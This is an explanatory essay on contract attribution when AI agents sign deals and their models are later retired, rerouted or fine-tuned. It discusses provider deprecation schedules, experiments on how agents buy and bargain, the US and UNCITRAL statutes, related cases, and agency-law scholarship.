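# Who is bound when an AI agent signs a contract and its model later changes

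## What changes when an AI agent's model changes?

An AI agent is a computer program, built around an AI model, that can act for a person or firm without anyone approving each step. It might book a flight, pay an invoice or agree the price of a delivery. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares a language model on its own, which produces text on request, to a copilot, and an agent to an autopilot. A user gives the agent a goal, and it plans the steps and carries them out with outside tools such as search engines and spreadsheets. In January 2025, OpenAI released its first agent, which ordered groceries and booked restaurant tables by typing and clicking in a web browser. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, use the term "transactional agents" for agents that can spend money or enter into contracts on someone's behalf.

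Companies release new versions of the models inside AI agents every few months and withdraw the old ones, usually after a year or two and occasionally after a few weeks. Commercial contracts often run longer than that, so the software that agreed to a contract may be gone or respond quite differently before the contract ends. Someone then has to work out whom the contract binds and to what.

### A contract for boxes

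A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. In the usual account, it forms when one side makes an offer (a proposal definite enough that a "yes" would settle the matter) and the other side accepts it on those terms. A reply that changes the terms is a counter-offer, which the first side may accept or reject. The parties are the persons, including companies, who owe the duties and can sue over them. The person who writes the words need not be a party. For example, when a clerk places an order for a firm, the firm owes the price, not the clerk.

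The example used throughout is invented. A wholesaler uses an AI agent to buy cardboard boxes. On 1 March the agent signs a contract for 10,000 boxes a month at €0.40 each for 24 months, a total of €96,000. The supplier also uses an agent, and a clause in the contract lets the two agents revise the price. In June the company that makes the wholesaler's model retires it, and a successor takes over. In September the wholesaler fine-tunes the successor, which means training it further on the wholesaler's own data. On 1 December the agent accepts a new price of €0.55. The monthly bill rises from €4,000 to €5,500, so the wholesaler will pay €22,500 more over the remaining 15 months.

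The wholesaler is called the deployer, the firm that uses the agent and for which the agent acts. The supplier is the counterparty, and the maker of the model is the provider. The person who is bound, the software that acted and the proof that links the two are separate matters, although it is easy to talk as if "the agent" owed the money, accepted the price and proved the deal. The events of June and September happened to the software.

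### The parts of an agent

That software has several parts, and no single company controls all of them. The central part is the model's weights, which are numbers set by training that determine how it responds. Some models are open, meaning anyone can download the weights and run them. Otherwise the provider keeps the weights on its own servers, and the wholesaler's software sends text there and gets text back.

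The instructions are a text sent to the model with each request that sets out what the agent is for and what it should avoid. The wholesaler writes most of it, though a company that sells ready-made agents may add passages. The agent's memory is a store of notes on earlier dealings, such as the supplier's previous quotes, kept by the wholesaler or its software supplier. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, so anything the agent needs to carry over from March to December must be in these notes. The tools are other programs the agent can use, such as a price database, an email account or a payment service. The wholesaler chooses them, and other companies often run them.

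The last part is the account or cryptographic key with which the agent signs. (A cryptographic key is a secret number used to produce signatures that other people can check.) The wholesaler holds it, but if a bank or marketplace issued it, the issuer can usually cancel it. It is also almost the only part the supplier ever sees. The supplier receives messages from the same account in December as in March, regardless of any changes to the agent's other parts.

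### Which changes a deployer notices

A provider can replace a model's weights while the name in the deployer's software stays the same. This happens when the software uses a model alias, a name such as "latest" that the provider can point at a different model. Google pointed its alias for the latest Gemini Flash model at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A deployer that started using the alias in January was using different weights by the summer, and no software failure had alerted it to the change.

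A model name that looks fixed can also come to refer to a different model. Google Cloud's *Model versions*, a guide for business customers, lists the plain name of Gemini 2.0 Flash as an alias for a numbered version. Google promises only that the models it labels stable "usually don't change". On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been on general release for eight weeks at an introductory price meant to run until the end of December. From that day, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so even deployers that had specified their model exactly got a different one.

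The same has happened to older models. In September Google told users that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a running copy of Google's announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and has sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. In this case some deployers will have found out quickly, because the new model handles certain technical settings differently and Google warned of breaking changes.

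An agent also gets new weights when its model is retired, meaning the provider stops serving it, but this change is usually harder to miss. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the schedule for the company's Claude models, a request to a retired model fails with an error. The agent then stops until someone, perhaps a contractor or a software supplier, gives it another model. The wholesaler's managers may not hear about the change, but a person has chosen it, whereas nobody on the deployer's side makes a choice when requests are rerouted automatically. In the box case, either could have happened in June.

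A successor may also not support settings that the old model accepted. For example, the newest version of Anthropic's interface no longer includes "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. A deployer that used a low temperature to keep its agent's answers consistent must now rely on written instructions instead.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights. The deployer knows about the change because it ordered the fine-tuning, but the counterparty does not. A fine-tuned model also depends on its base model, and OpenAI shuts both down on the same date. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. Since July 2026, only organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could start a new job, and from 6 January 2027 no organisation can. Google Cloud blocks new tuning of a model one month before the model's retirement.

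Other changes leave the model's weights the same. An employee of the wholesaler may rewrite a line of the agent's instructions. The company that runs a tool may alter it, and the deployer may learn of this late or never. In September 2026 Google replaced the May version of its Antigravity agent, a general-purpose agent that runs on Google's servers, and shut the old version down 18 days later. The new version had different built-in tools, which edited a file by replacing particular lines instead of rewriting the whole file. Google told customers who read only the agent's final text that they needed to change only the version name. Two months later, according to Releasebot, Google made the new Gemini 4 Hydrogen the agent's default model, so the weights also changed for customers who had kept the default.

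Copying an agent doesn't change any part of it. A deployer can run hundreds of copies, called instances, at once with the same weights, instructions and key. But each instance deals with different counterparties, and if each keeps its own memory, they will soon be working from different information. The deployer may not know how many instances are running at a given moment, since some software starts new ones automatically when work piles up.

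### How long providers keep a model

Deprecation is the notice a provider gives before retiring a model. How much notice a deployer gets depends on the provider, the type of model and where the deployer buys access. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access to many models, gives as little as two weeks.

| Source of the model | Minimum notice | Requests after the date | Recent case |
|---|---|---|---|
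| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Fail | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: notice 14 April 2026, retirement 15 June |
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Fail | GPT-5: notice 11 June 2026, shutdown 11 December |
| Google, Gemini interface for developers | No fixed period in its release notes | Fail for some models, go to a newer model for others | Gemini 3.7 Flash: notice and rerouting both on 8 October 2026 |
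| Google Cloud | No fixed period; Google sets the date once the next stable version is out | Usually fail | Gemini 2.0 Flash: release February 2025, retirement 1 June 2026 |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days, though it may follow the provider's dates for models such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's | Fail | |

The retirement of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 closely fits the box case. A wholesaler that signed a contract on 1 March 2026 through an agent built on Sonnet 4 would have received notice six weeks later, and the model was retired by mid-June. No retirement date had been announced at the time of signing, so neither side could have written it into the contract.

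Anthropic now commits to keeping its newest models available for at least a year after release, so Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, will remain available until at least 9 November 2027. In practice, its models have not lasted much longer than a year; Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. At OpenAI, GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months, GPT-4.1 21 months, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 29 months. A 24-month contract will therefore last longer than most of the models that could have signed it. Google retires some models much sooner. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks, and Gemini 4 Argon will last nine. Google released Argon on 13 October 2026 and, according to Releasebot, will redirect all requests for it to another model from 15 December.

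The minimum notice periods have exceptions. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Its schedule gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, although its rule for generally available models is six months. A developer on the OpenAI community forum complained on 30 October that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity that keeps a model running for them after its shutdown date. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, but it does not serve those models.

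Providers email the notices to their customers and post them on their own websites. The box supplier is not a customer of the wholesaler's provider, and nobody notifies it of the change.

### How much conduct changes with the model

A change of model matters here because the new version may buy or bargain differently from the old one. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop, showed a model eight products of one kind in two rows of four, and asked it to buy one for a typical person. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release during the study, they reran a subset of the trials with the same products and prices, shuffling only the positions on the page. One Fitbit watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points, and a Kenmore washing machine's fell by nearly 26. The most frequently chosen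 brands of office lamp and toilet paper also changed.

The preview had also slightly favoured products in the bottom row, whereas the official version clearly favoured those in the top row. Allouah and colleagues estimated that moving a product up a row multiplied its odds of selection by about 0.93 in the preview and about 1.8 in the official version.

The researchers also tested whether a model's behavior could change while its name stayed the same. In late September 2025, they repeated trials from early August. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had become significantly more likely to choose from the top row. An outside test cannot show whether Google changed the weights or another part of the system, but a deployer who tracked only the model's name would have missed the change.

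Some differences between versions are improvements. When one of several otherwise identical products cost 1 per cent less, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick it in more than 63 per cent of trials, and GPT-4o in more than 25 per cent. GPT-4.1, a later model, missed a slightly cheaper item about 9 per cent of the time.

Changing an agent's instructions can affect its choices as much as changing its model. Allouah and colleagues added an instruction to prioritise price and ignore position on the page. Under the original wording, a 10 per cent price cut raised a product's odds of selection by roughly 20 per cent in each of the three models. Under the new wording, the same cut raised the odds by 81 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4, 101 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 165 per cent in GPT-4.1. Position still affected which products the models selected, but less than before.

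The box contract's revision clause calls for bargaining, and Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to that than choosing from a page of fixed prices does. In December 2025 the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to sell and buy. It turned the answers into instructions for one agent per person. The agents then haggled on an office messaging system and closed deals without anyone's prior approval. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, then the smallest, instead. Employees carried out the deals from only one run, an all-Opus one, later handing over real goods for 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

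Each person had what was in effect one agent in four copies, some with different weights, and the copies made different contracts. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, Anthropic found that Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. Opus users also closed about two more deals each.

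The owners mostly could not tell the difference. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 ranked the results of the Haiku run higher. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to the prices it got, once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that the aggressive sellers had set. This is somewhat at odds with the mock shop, where instructions had a strong effect. Possibly a model can simply follow an instruction to "prefer the cheaper item", whereas "negotiate hard" requires a skill that its weights may lack.

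The participants were colleagues trading small things with their employer's money. Opus and Haiku are a large and a small model of the same generation, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of an ordinary update. Neither experiment fine-tuned a model. Sonnet 4 has since been retired, requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash are now redirected, and GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.5 both have shutdown dates in January 2027. The exact figures will not carry over to their successors. It seems much safer to assume that a change of model can shift purchases and prices by commercially serious amounts without the owner noticing.

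The price of the boxes rose 37.5 per cent, from €0.40 to €0.55. The average price gap between Haiku and Opus as buyers was about 12 per cent of the average price, and the gap on the folding bike was 70 per cent, so a change of weights could explain a rise of that size. But cardboard may have become more expensive, and the March model might have accepted €0.55 too. Finding out would require putting the December offer to the agent as it was in March, and the provider stopped serving that model in June.

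## Who is bound when an AI agent signs?

Under the main US statutes and the United Nations model law on automated contracting, a contract that an AI agent makes binds the person who uses the agent, never the software. All of these laws depend on attribution, which means treating a system's output as the act of a particular person. The US statutes mostly leave attribution to older law, while the model law has its own rule. In the box example, the wholesaler is bound under either approach and has owed the supplier €4,000 a month since 1 March.

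### The uniform state act

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of lawyers that writes uniform laws for the states, wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) as a draft statute. It has force only where a state legislature enacts it, and every state except New York has done so. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, for example, repeats the act's rule on automated transactions almost word for word. The commissioners also wrote official comments on each section, which courts may consult but do not have to follow.

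The commissioners had in mind web shops and electronic data interchange, in which companies' computers exchange orders in a fixed format. In one of their examples, a carmaker's computer sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it and processes the shipment without anyone looking at it. That is close to what happened on 1 March, except that the carmaker's computer stays within limits someone set beforehand and does not bargain.

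Section 2(6) defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", wholly or partly without an individual's review. Under section 2(2), a transaction is automated if no individual ordinarily reviews what one or both sides' systems do in forming or carrying out a contract. A transaction takes place between persons, and section 2(12) defines a "person" as a human being, a company or some other legal or commercial entity. A program can therefore take part in a transaction without being a party to it.

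Under section 14(1), the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or of the terms they reached. The rule therefore covers the deal of 1 March, which no human being at either firm knew was being struck. It also answers an old objection to contracts made by machines, which is that a contract needs two parties who intend to deal with each other. According to the commissioners' comment, that intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine". On this view, the wholesaler formed its intention when it set up an agent to buy boxes and did not need to form a new one for each order. Section 14(2) covers contracts between a program and a human being, so the result would be the same if a sales clerk had answered for the supplier.

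Section 14 establishes that there can be a contract but does not identify the parties. A court turns to section 9(a) to identify them. Under that section, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". This is nearly circular when read alone, but under the comment a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, and a court should not ascribe a record to a machine. The commissioners give three examples of purchase orders, all attributable to the same person. She types her own name on the first, an authorised employee types it for her on the second, and her computer issues the third after receiving stock information within certain parameters.

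One of the two dated passages in the comments contrasts the machine with "the person operating or programing the machine". In 1999 a single firm would often have done both. Today the wholesaler operates the agent and the provider has trained the weights, so the phrase could mean either. The act's prefatory note is clearer, because it states that the actions of electronic agents bind "the user of the machine", whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction. The user here is the wholesaler, not the provider, because the wholesaler uses the agent to buy boxes.

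The other passage is the comment on electronic agents, which describes them as tools with "no independent volition" that work only within their preset programming. The commissioners suspected that this might not last. They quoted a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison, "Can Computers Make Contracts?", on computers that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and suggested that courts could construe the definition to recognise such abilities. This looks like a weak basis for a deployer who wants to get out of a deal to argue that a language-model agent is no longer a tool and so falls outside the rule for tools. The enacted definition depends on the absence of human review and doesn't require preset programming. A court that followed the comment would extend the definition to newer software, which would bring that software under section 14. The comment also doesn't indicate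 who would owe the money instead of the user.

The act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, although their conduct can show that agreement. Ordinary contract law still governs whether an exchange of messages amounts to offer and acceptance and, apart from some rules on errors in section 10, what happens when one side has made a mistake.

### New York and the federal act

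New York's own Electronic Signatures and Records Act gives an electronic signature the same effect as a handwritten one and an electronic record the same effect as a paper one. It has no provision on electronic agents, so a New York court has no state counterpart to section 14 to apply.

Federal law fills part of the gap. The U.S. Congress' *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000), usually called E-SIGN, applies to transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. Under section 101(h) of the act, codified in U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* as section 7001(h) of title 15, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, provided that the agents' actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

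Congress did not add a test for meeting this condition. E-SIGN removes one reason for rejecting the contract and leaves other law to connect the agent's act to a person. In New York that law is the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case. Lawyers disagree about which common-law rules fit software. According to *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026), Deborah DeMott, a leading scholar of agency law, treats an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and denies that it is the legal agent of either.

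Section 7002 limits how states can depart from the federal rule. A state can displace it by enacting the uniform act in its 1999 form, or set alternative procedures for electronic records and signatures that are consistent with E-SIGN and do not favour a particular technology. So in most of the country a court will start from the uniform act. In New York, a court still cannot invalidate a contract for an interstate sale merely because software made it.

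Because both American texts contain the word "solely", a contract made by an agent can still fail for any reason that would defeat a contract made by people, such as the goods being illegal or the parties never agreeing on a price.

### The UN model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt. It completed its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and that December the General Assembly recommended that all states consider it. A model law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators and judges that explains the articles paragraph by paragraph.

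UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which more than 90 states had enacted by 2024, already has a rule on messages from automated systems, and a 2005 convention recognises contracts that such systems form. Kern (2026) nevertheless holds that these older texts do not address autonomous actions by AI. The guide takes a milder view. It describes automated contracting as electronic contracting with less human involvement, but says that treating it as nothing more could hide obstacles to applying existing law when an AI system makes complex choices.

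Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The word "necessary" is there so that human supervision alone does not exclude a system. If the wholesaler's purchasing manager had looked over some of the agent's orders, the agent would still have been an automated system. Article 1 also covers systems that may give different outputs for the same input, as language models commonly do. UNCITRAL avoided the word "autonomous" so as not to imply that software has a will of its own.

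Under article 2, the law covers every stage of a contract, from the first offer to a change of terms or a termination, so the revised price of 1 December comes under the same attribution rule as the original deal. Under article 5, the counterpart of section 14, a court may not deny validity to a contract solely because no human reviewed or intervened in its formation. The same protection covers single steps such as an acceptance or a notice. The parties can still agree otherwise. If the box contract required a manager to approve every price change, article 5 would not make a change valid when only the agents had approved it.

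Article 7, on attribution, is the most relevant part of the model law here. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies between them. They might agree, for instance, that every message signed with a certain key counts as the wholesaler's. Without such a procedure, article 7(2) attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL aimed to identify whoever has the strongest link to the action, judged objectively and in light of all the circumstances. An action can therefore be attributed to a user who doesn't know about the system's individual operations, without a court having to work out what the user was thinking.

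Paragraph 66 of the guide lists five factors that may help identify this person. Here is how they apply to the agent's acceptance on 1 March.

| Factor | Wholesaler | Provider of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who deploys the system | Put the agent to work buying boxes | Supplies one component |
| Who controls the system's operating parameters and the action | Wrote most of the instructions, chose the tools, holds the key | Set the weights but had no say in this purchase |
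| Who benefits from the action | Receives the boxes | Earns a fee for use of the model, whatever the agent buys |
| Nature and purpose of the contract | Needs boxes for its business | Has no use for the boxes |
| Trade usages and practices between the parties | Deals with the supplier | Has no dealings with the supplier |

The guide does not rank the factors, and here it doesn't need to, since they nearly all point to the wholesaler.

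Under article 7(3), a party cannot defeat attribution just by showing that the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's working group also considered a separate rule for establishing what a party intended or knew when software acted for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation, much as the American commissioners did in 1999. The group dropped the idea because legal systems differ too much on the point, and left the question to judges.

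Under Article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule does not escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise. According to the guide, this rule covers failure to perform a contract. If the wholesaler's agent failed to pay for April's boxes, the wholesaler would be in breach, just as it would be if a bookkeeper had forgotten to pay.

The 2024 text has legal force only where a state enacts it, and it is unclear whether any state has done so yet. UNCITRAL (2026) keeps a status table of its treaties and model laws, last revised on 1 September, and anyone who wants to rely on article 7 in a particular country needs to check that country's entry and its legislation. The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade, which covers automated contracting according to CILJ, offers an indirect route. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*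 explains that it is meant to help member states adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts. It too must be enacted to have legal force. In the meantime, parties can get much of the effect of article 7 by writing an attribution procedure into their contract.

### Why attribution is not liability

In article 7, attribution means linking an output to a person instead of to the system. Article 7(4) leaves the legal consequences of that link, including liability, to other rules. Attribution is usually the first step towards liability, but an output can be attributable to a firm without the firm being liable for it.

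Suppose that in February the wholesaler's agent had asked the supplier for a price list. The request would have been the wholesaler's, but the wholesaler would have owed nothing, because asking for prices is not accepting an offer. Or suppose the agent had accepted a price of €40 a box because of a misplaced decimal point. That acceptance would also have been the wholesaler's. Whether the wholesaler could get out of it would depend on the law of mistake and, where enacted, the model law's optional article 8 on unexpected actions.

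The difference between the two ideas also explains why article 7 can leave out the provider. If a defect in the model led the agent to buy ten times too many boxes, the supplier would still claim the price from the wholesaler. The wholesaler might then have a claim against the provider, which the model law does not affect. Attribution identifies the person the supplier has to deal with, who may not be the one who finally bears the loss.

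Authentication is a separate matter, concerning whether a message came from the system or person it appears to come from. If a thief copied the wholesaler's key and used it to order boxes, the first thing to establish would be that the wholesaler's agent never sent the order. UNCITRAL kept authentication out of article 7. Under section 9 of the uniform act, it is part of the evidence. A party may use a security procedure, such as a cryptographic signature, to prove whose act a record was, and the other side may respond with evidence of forgery.

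### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI system is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024. Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. According to the chatbot, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him the difference. It argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

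The case is a limited guide to agents that make contracts. Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly given him false information, and the tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract with him. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Still, the airline failed when it tried to treat its software as the responsible party, and other companies have failed since. *Courts to Companies* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, described courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay when their chatbots invented policies.

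According to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), a federal appeals court has since held that when an AI agent enters a password-protected site, the person who directed it there is responsible, not the developer or the agent. This allocation resembles article 7(2). The ruling is more useful than *Moffatt* on one point, because the court had to choose between a user and a developer, while in *Moffatt* the airline was the only candidate apart from the chatbot. But different rules govern access to a website and consent to a contract, so a court deciding a contract dispute could treat the ruling as only an analogy.

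No court appears to have decided whether a contract made by a language-model agent binds its deployer. The leading appeal on contracts between programs, Singapore's *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), concerned trading software with fixed rules and was decided largely under the law of mistake. For now, the answer depends on the wording of the statutes and the drafters' comments. These are fairly clear in a simple case, but nobody knows how a judge would treat a deployer who could show that its agent went far beyond what it was set up to do.

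### The box contract on 1 March

Suppose the parties chose Massachusetts law for the box contract. Both firms' agents are electronic agents, since each is a program that a firm uses to respond to the other's messages without anyone's review. If one agent made a definite offer and the other accepted it, ordinary contract law treats that as an agreement, and section 14(1) prevents either firm from objecting that no human was involved. It doesn't matter that nobody at the supplier opened the acceptance, because under section 15(e) a firm can receive an electronic record without any individual knowing about it.

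Under section 2(8), an electronic signature needs a person who executes or adopts it with the intent to sign. A court would most likely find that intent in the wholesaler's decision to give its agent a key for signing purchase contracts. Section 9(a) then makes the signed contract the wholesaler's act. The supplier could prove this with the key, the name and delivery address in the order, or records of earlier purchases from the same account. The condition in E-SIGN is met for the same reason. The wholesaler owes €96,000 over 24 months and, by the same reasoning, the supplier owes 10,000 boxes a month.

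None of these steps depends on which weights were running. If the wholesaler discovers in April that its provider had pointed the model alias at a new model on 28 February, then the agent that accepted €0.40 was running on weights that nobody at the wholesaler had tested or knew about. But the agent was still a program the wholesaler used to buy boxes, which is all the definition of an electronic agent requires. Under the model law, the wholesaler was still the person using the system for that purpose, and article 7(3) means it is not enough for the wholesaler to reply that it was surprised.

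The second factor in paragraph 66, control over the system's operating parameters, is the one most closely related to the model. The provider controls the weights, and its control is more complete if it can replace them without telling anyone. But the factor concerns who has control, and the provider controls both the old weights and the new ones. A change of version would therefore not make the acceptance someone else's act, though it might give the wholesaler evidence for another argument, such as one about what it could reasonably have expected its agent to do.

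This is a sensible result for the supplier, which sees only an account and a signature. If attribution depended on the model's weights, the supplier could not tell whether the wholesaler was bound without inspecting software on someone else's servers. The wholesaler can manage the risk to some extent by specifying a fixed version where the provider offers one, testing the agent regularly or capping its spending.

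### Platforms and shared agents

Attribution becomes harder when one firm runs the agent and another wants the goods. The older UNCITRAL texts assumed that the parties, or people working for them, programmed or operated the systems. The 2024 text allows for parties that use someone else's system, over which they may have little control.

Suppose the wholesaler has no agent of its own and asks an online marketplace to find 10,000 boxes a month for at most €0.42 each. The marketplace's agent chooses a supplier and closes the deal, and the same system also sells for that supplier. Under article 7(2), the fact that the marketplace operates the system is not decisive. The wholesaler used it to buy and the supplier used it to sell, so the natural reading is that they are the parties. But the marketplace wrote the instructions, chose the tools and picked the supplier, so the factor of control points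 to the marketplace as a party. If it also takes a margin on every box, it shares in the benefit too, and at some point it starts to look like a dealer that buys boxes and resells them. The guide doesn't explain how to weigh factors that conflict.

The uniform act is no easier to apply here, because the marketplace is clearly "operating" the machine, as the comment on section 9 puts it, and the wholesaler is at least one of its users.

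Most marketplaces can avoid the problem through their terms of membership. If every member agrees that a deal closed by the marketplace's agent is a contract between the buyer and the seller it names, article 7(1) gives effect to that agreement. The wording is slightly puzzling, since article 7(1) applies "as between the parties to a contract" and the dispute may be about who those parties are. UNCITRAL evidently did not see this as an obstacle, because the guide relies on the same paragraph to identify the parties when a third party runs the system. If a supplier never joined the marketplace, it has not accepted the membership terms, so article 7(2) and the five factors would apply to its dispute.

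It can also be unclear who is bound when one agent serves several people. Suppose three wholesalers deploy a shared purchasing agent to get better prices, all three give it instructions, and it orders 10,000 boxes without naming a buyer. Article 7(2) refers to "the person" who uses the system for that purpose, and the guide does not explain how to choose among several users or whether they could owe the price jointly. A court would probably look at details of the order, such as the delivery address or payment account, and at whose request prompted it. Under the uniform act, too, the supplier may prove whose act it was "in any manner", and the commissioners' comments mention the content of a record and the parties' past dealings. Good records or a separate key for each firm would settle many of these cases.

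The person who uses the agent may also be acting for someone else. If a purchasing company uses an AI agent to buy boxes on behalf of a client, Article 7 attributes the order to the purchasing company. Under the guide, the law of agency determines whether the order also binds the client. If an employee connects an AI agent to the firm's purchasing account without asking anyone, the order is likewise attributed to the employee, who used the system. Whether the firm has to pay depends on the authority it gave the employee or led the supplier to believe the employee had.

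## Is an AI agent an agent in law?

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can bind the principal to third parties. A company's buyer is an agent, and so is a dealer who buys paintings for a collector. Software firms also call their products agents, and lawyers disagree about how much of agency law applies to them. The disagreement hardly matters for the contract of 1 March, since the statutes attribute the AI agent's acceptance to the wholesaler either way. It matters more once the model changes, because agency law has rules on when an agent's power to bind the principal ends and when an agent's knowledge counts as the principal's. Both depend on being able to tell when one agent has replaced another. No such rules apply to tools such as fax machines.

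American courts have not settled which approach to take. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, lists agency law among the existing frameworks courts may try, along with product liability and contract law.

### What the Restatement requires

American judges usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, although it is not a statute. Section 1.01, as printed in the Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal agrees that the agent will act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, which means that the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit.

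The wholesaler's AI agent fits part of this definition. It buys boxes on the wholesaler's behalf, and the wholesaler controls it through instructions. But it isn't a person, and it is hard to see how it could consent. Under the Restatement's commentary, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. Kleinberger (2011) applies the same rule in a textbook on agency to a program that serves as an intermediary between two parties.

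An AI model doesn't qualify as an agent because it isn't a legal person, even if it bargains better than most adults. Ability matters little under section 3.05, which allows almost any person to be an agent, including a child too young to make a binding contract of their own. The words "at present" leave room for change, for instance if a legislature gave software legal personality.

### The case for treating it as a tool

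Deborah DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its reporter, compared an electronic agent to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, written around the time the Restatement was published. If the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty machine. She contrasted this with an employee who injures someone while on a "frolic" of his own. The employer may escape liability because the employee had stopped doing the employer's work. A program has no private business to pursue, so its user cannot use the same defense.

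In a 2026 article, DeMott maintains that today's AI agent is "an instrumentality." Mik, who reviewed the article, agrees and adds a practical reason. A legal agent can owe compensation to its principal or to third parties, so it needs assets of its own, and software has none. On this view, the tool's complexity and independence make no legal difference.

Adrian McCullagh, an Australian scholar, reaches the same result by reasoning from legal personality. According to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), he treats "AI agent" as a label for what the technology does. A system without legal personality cannot give legal assent, take on fiduciary duties or hold property, so it cannot be a trustee. McCullagh draws on British and Australian law as well as American, which suggests that the tool view is not unique to the Restatement. He also finds that this view leaves a gap when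 an outsider hacks an AI system and causes loss, because the victim may have no good claim against the developer or the deployer. He supports considering statutory strict liability or compulsory insurance.

### Borrowing from agency law

Several scholars accept that an AI agent is not a legal person but still find agency law useful. They disagree about how much of it to apply.

Kolt uses agency law, together with the economics of delegation, mainly to diagnose the problems AI agents raise. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, when it must report back and whether it may pass work to other agents. Principals have long had these problems with human agents, and usually respond by designing incentives, monitoring the work and enforcing duties. Kolt doubts these remedies will work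 well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) treats agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet". It opposes applying that law directly to software and proposes that engineers meet the same goals by technical means. An example from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) shows why. A principal tells a human agent to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery, and the agent spends $150. If that exceeded the agent's authority, the agent owes the extra $50. An AI agent cannot pay, so the deployer needs another way to control spending, such as a limit in the payment service. Changing the model's weights does not affect such a limit.

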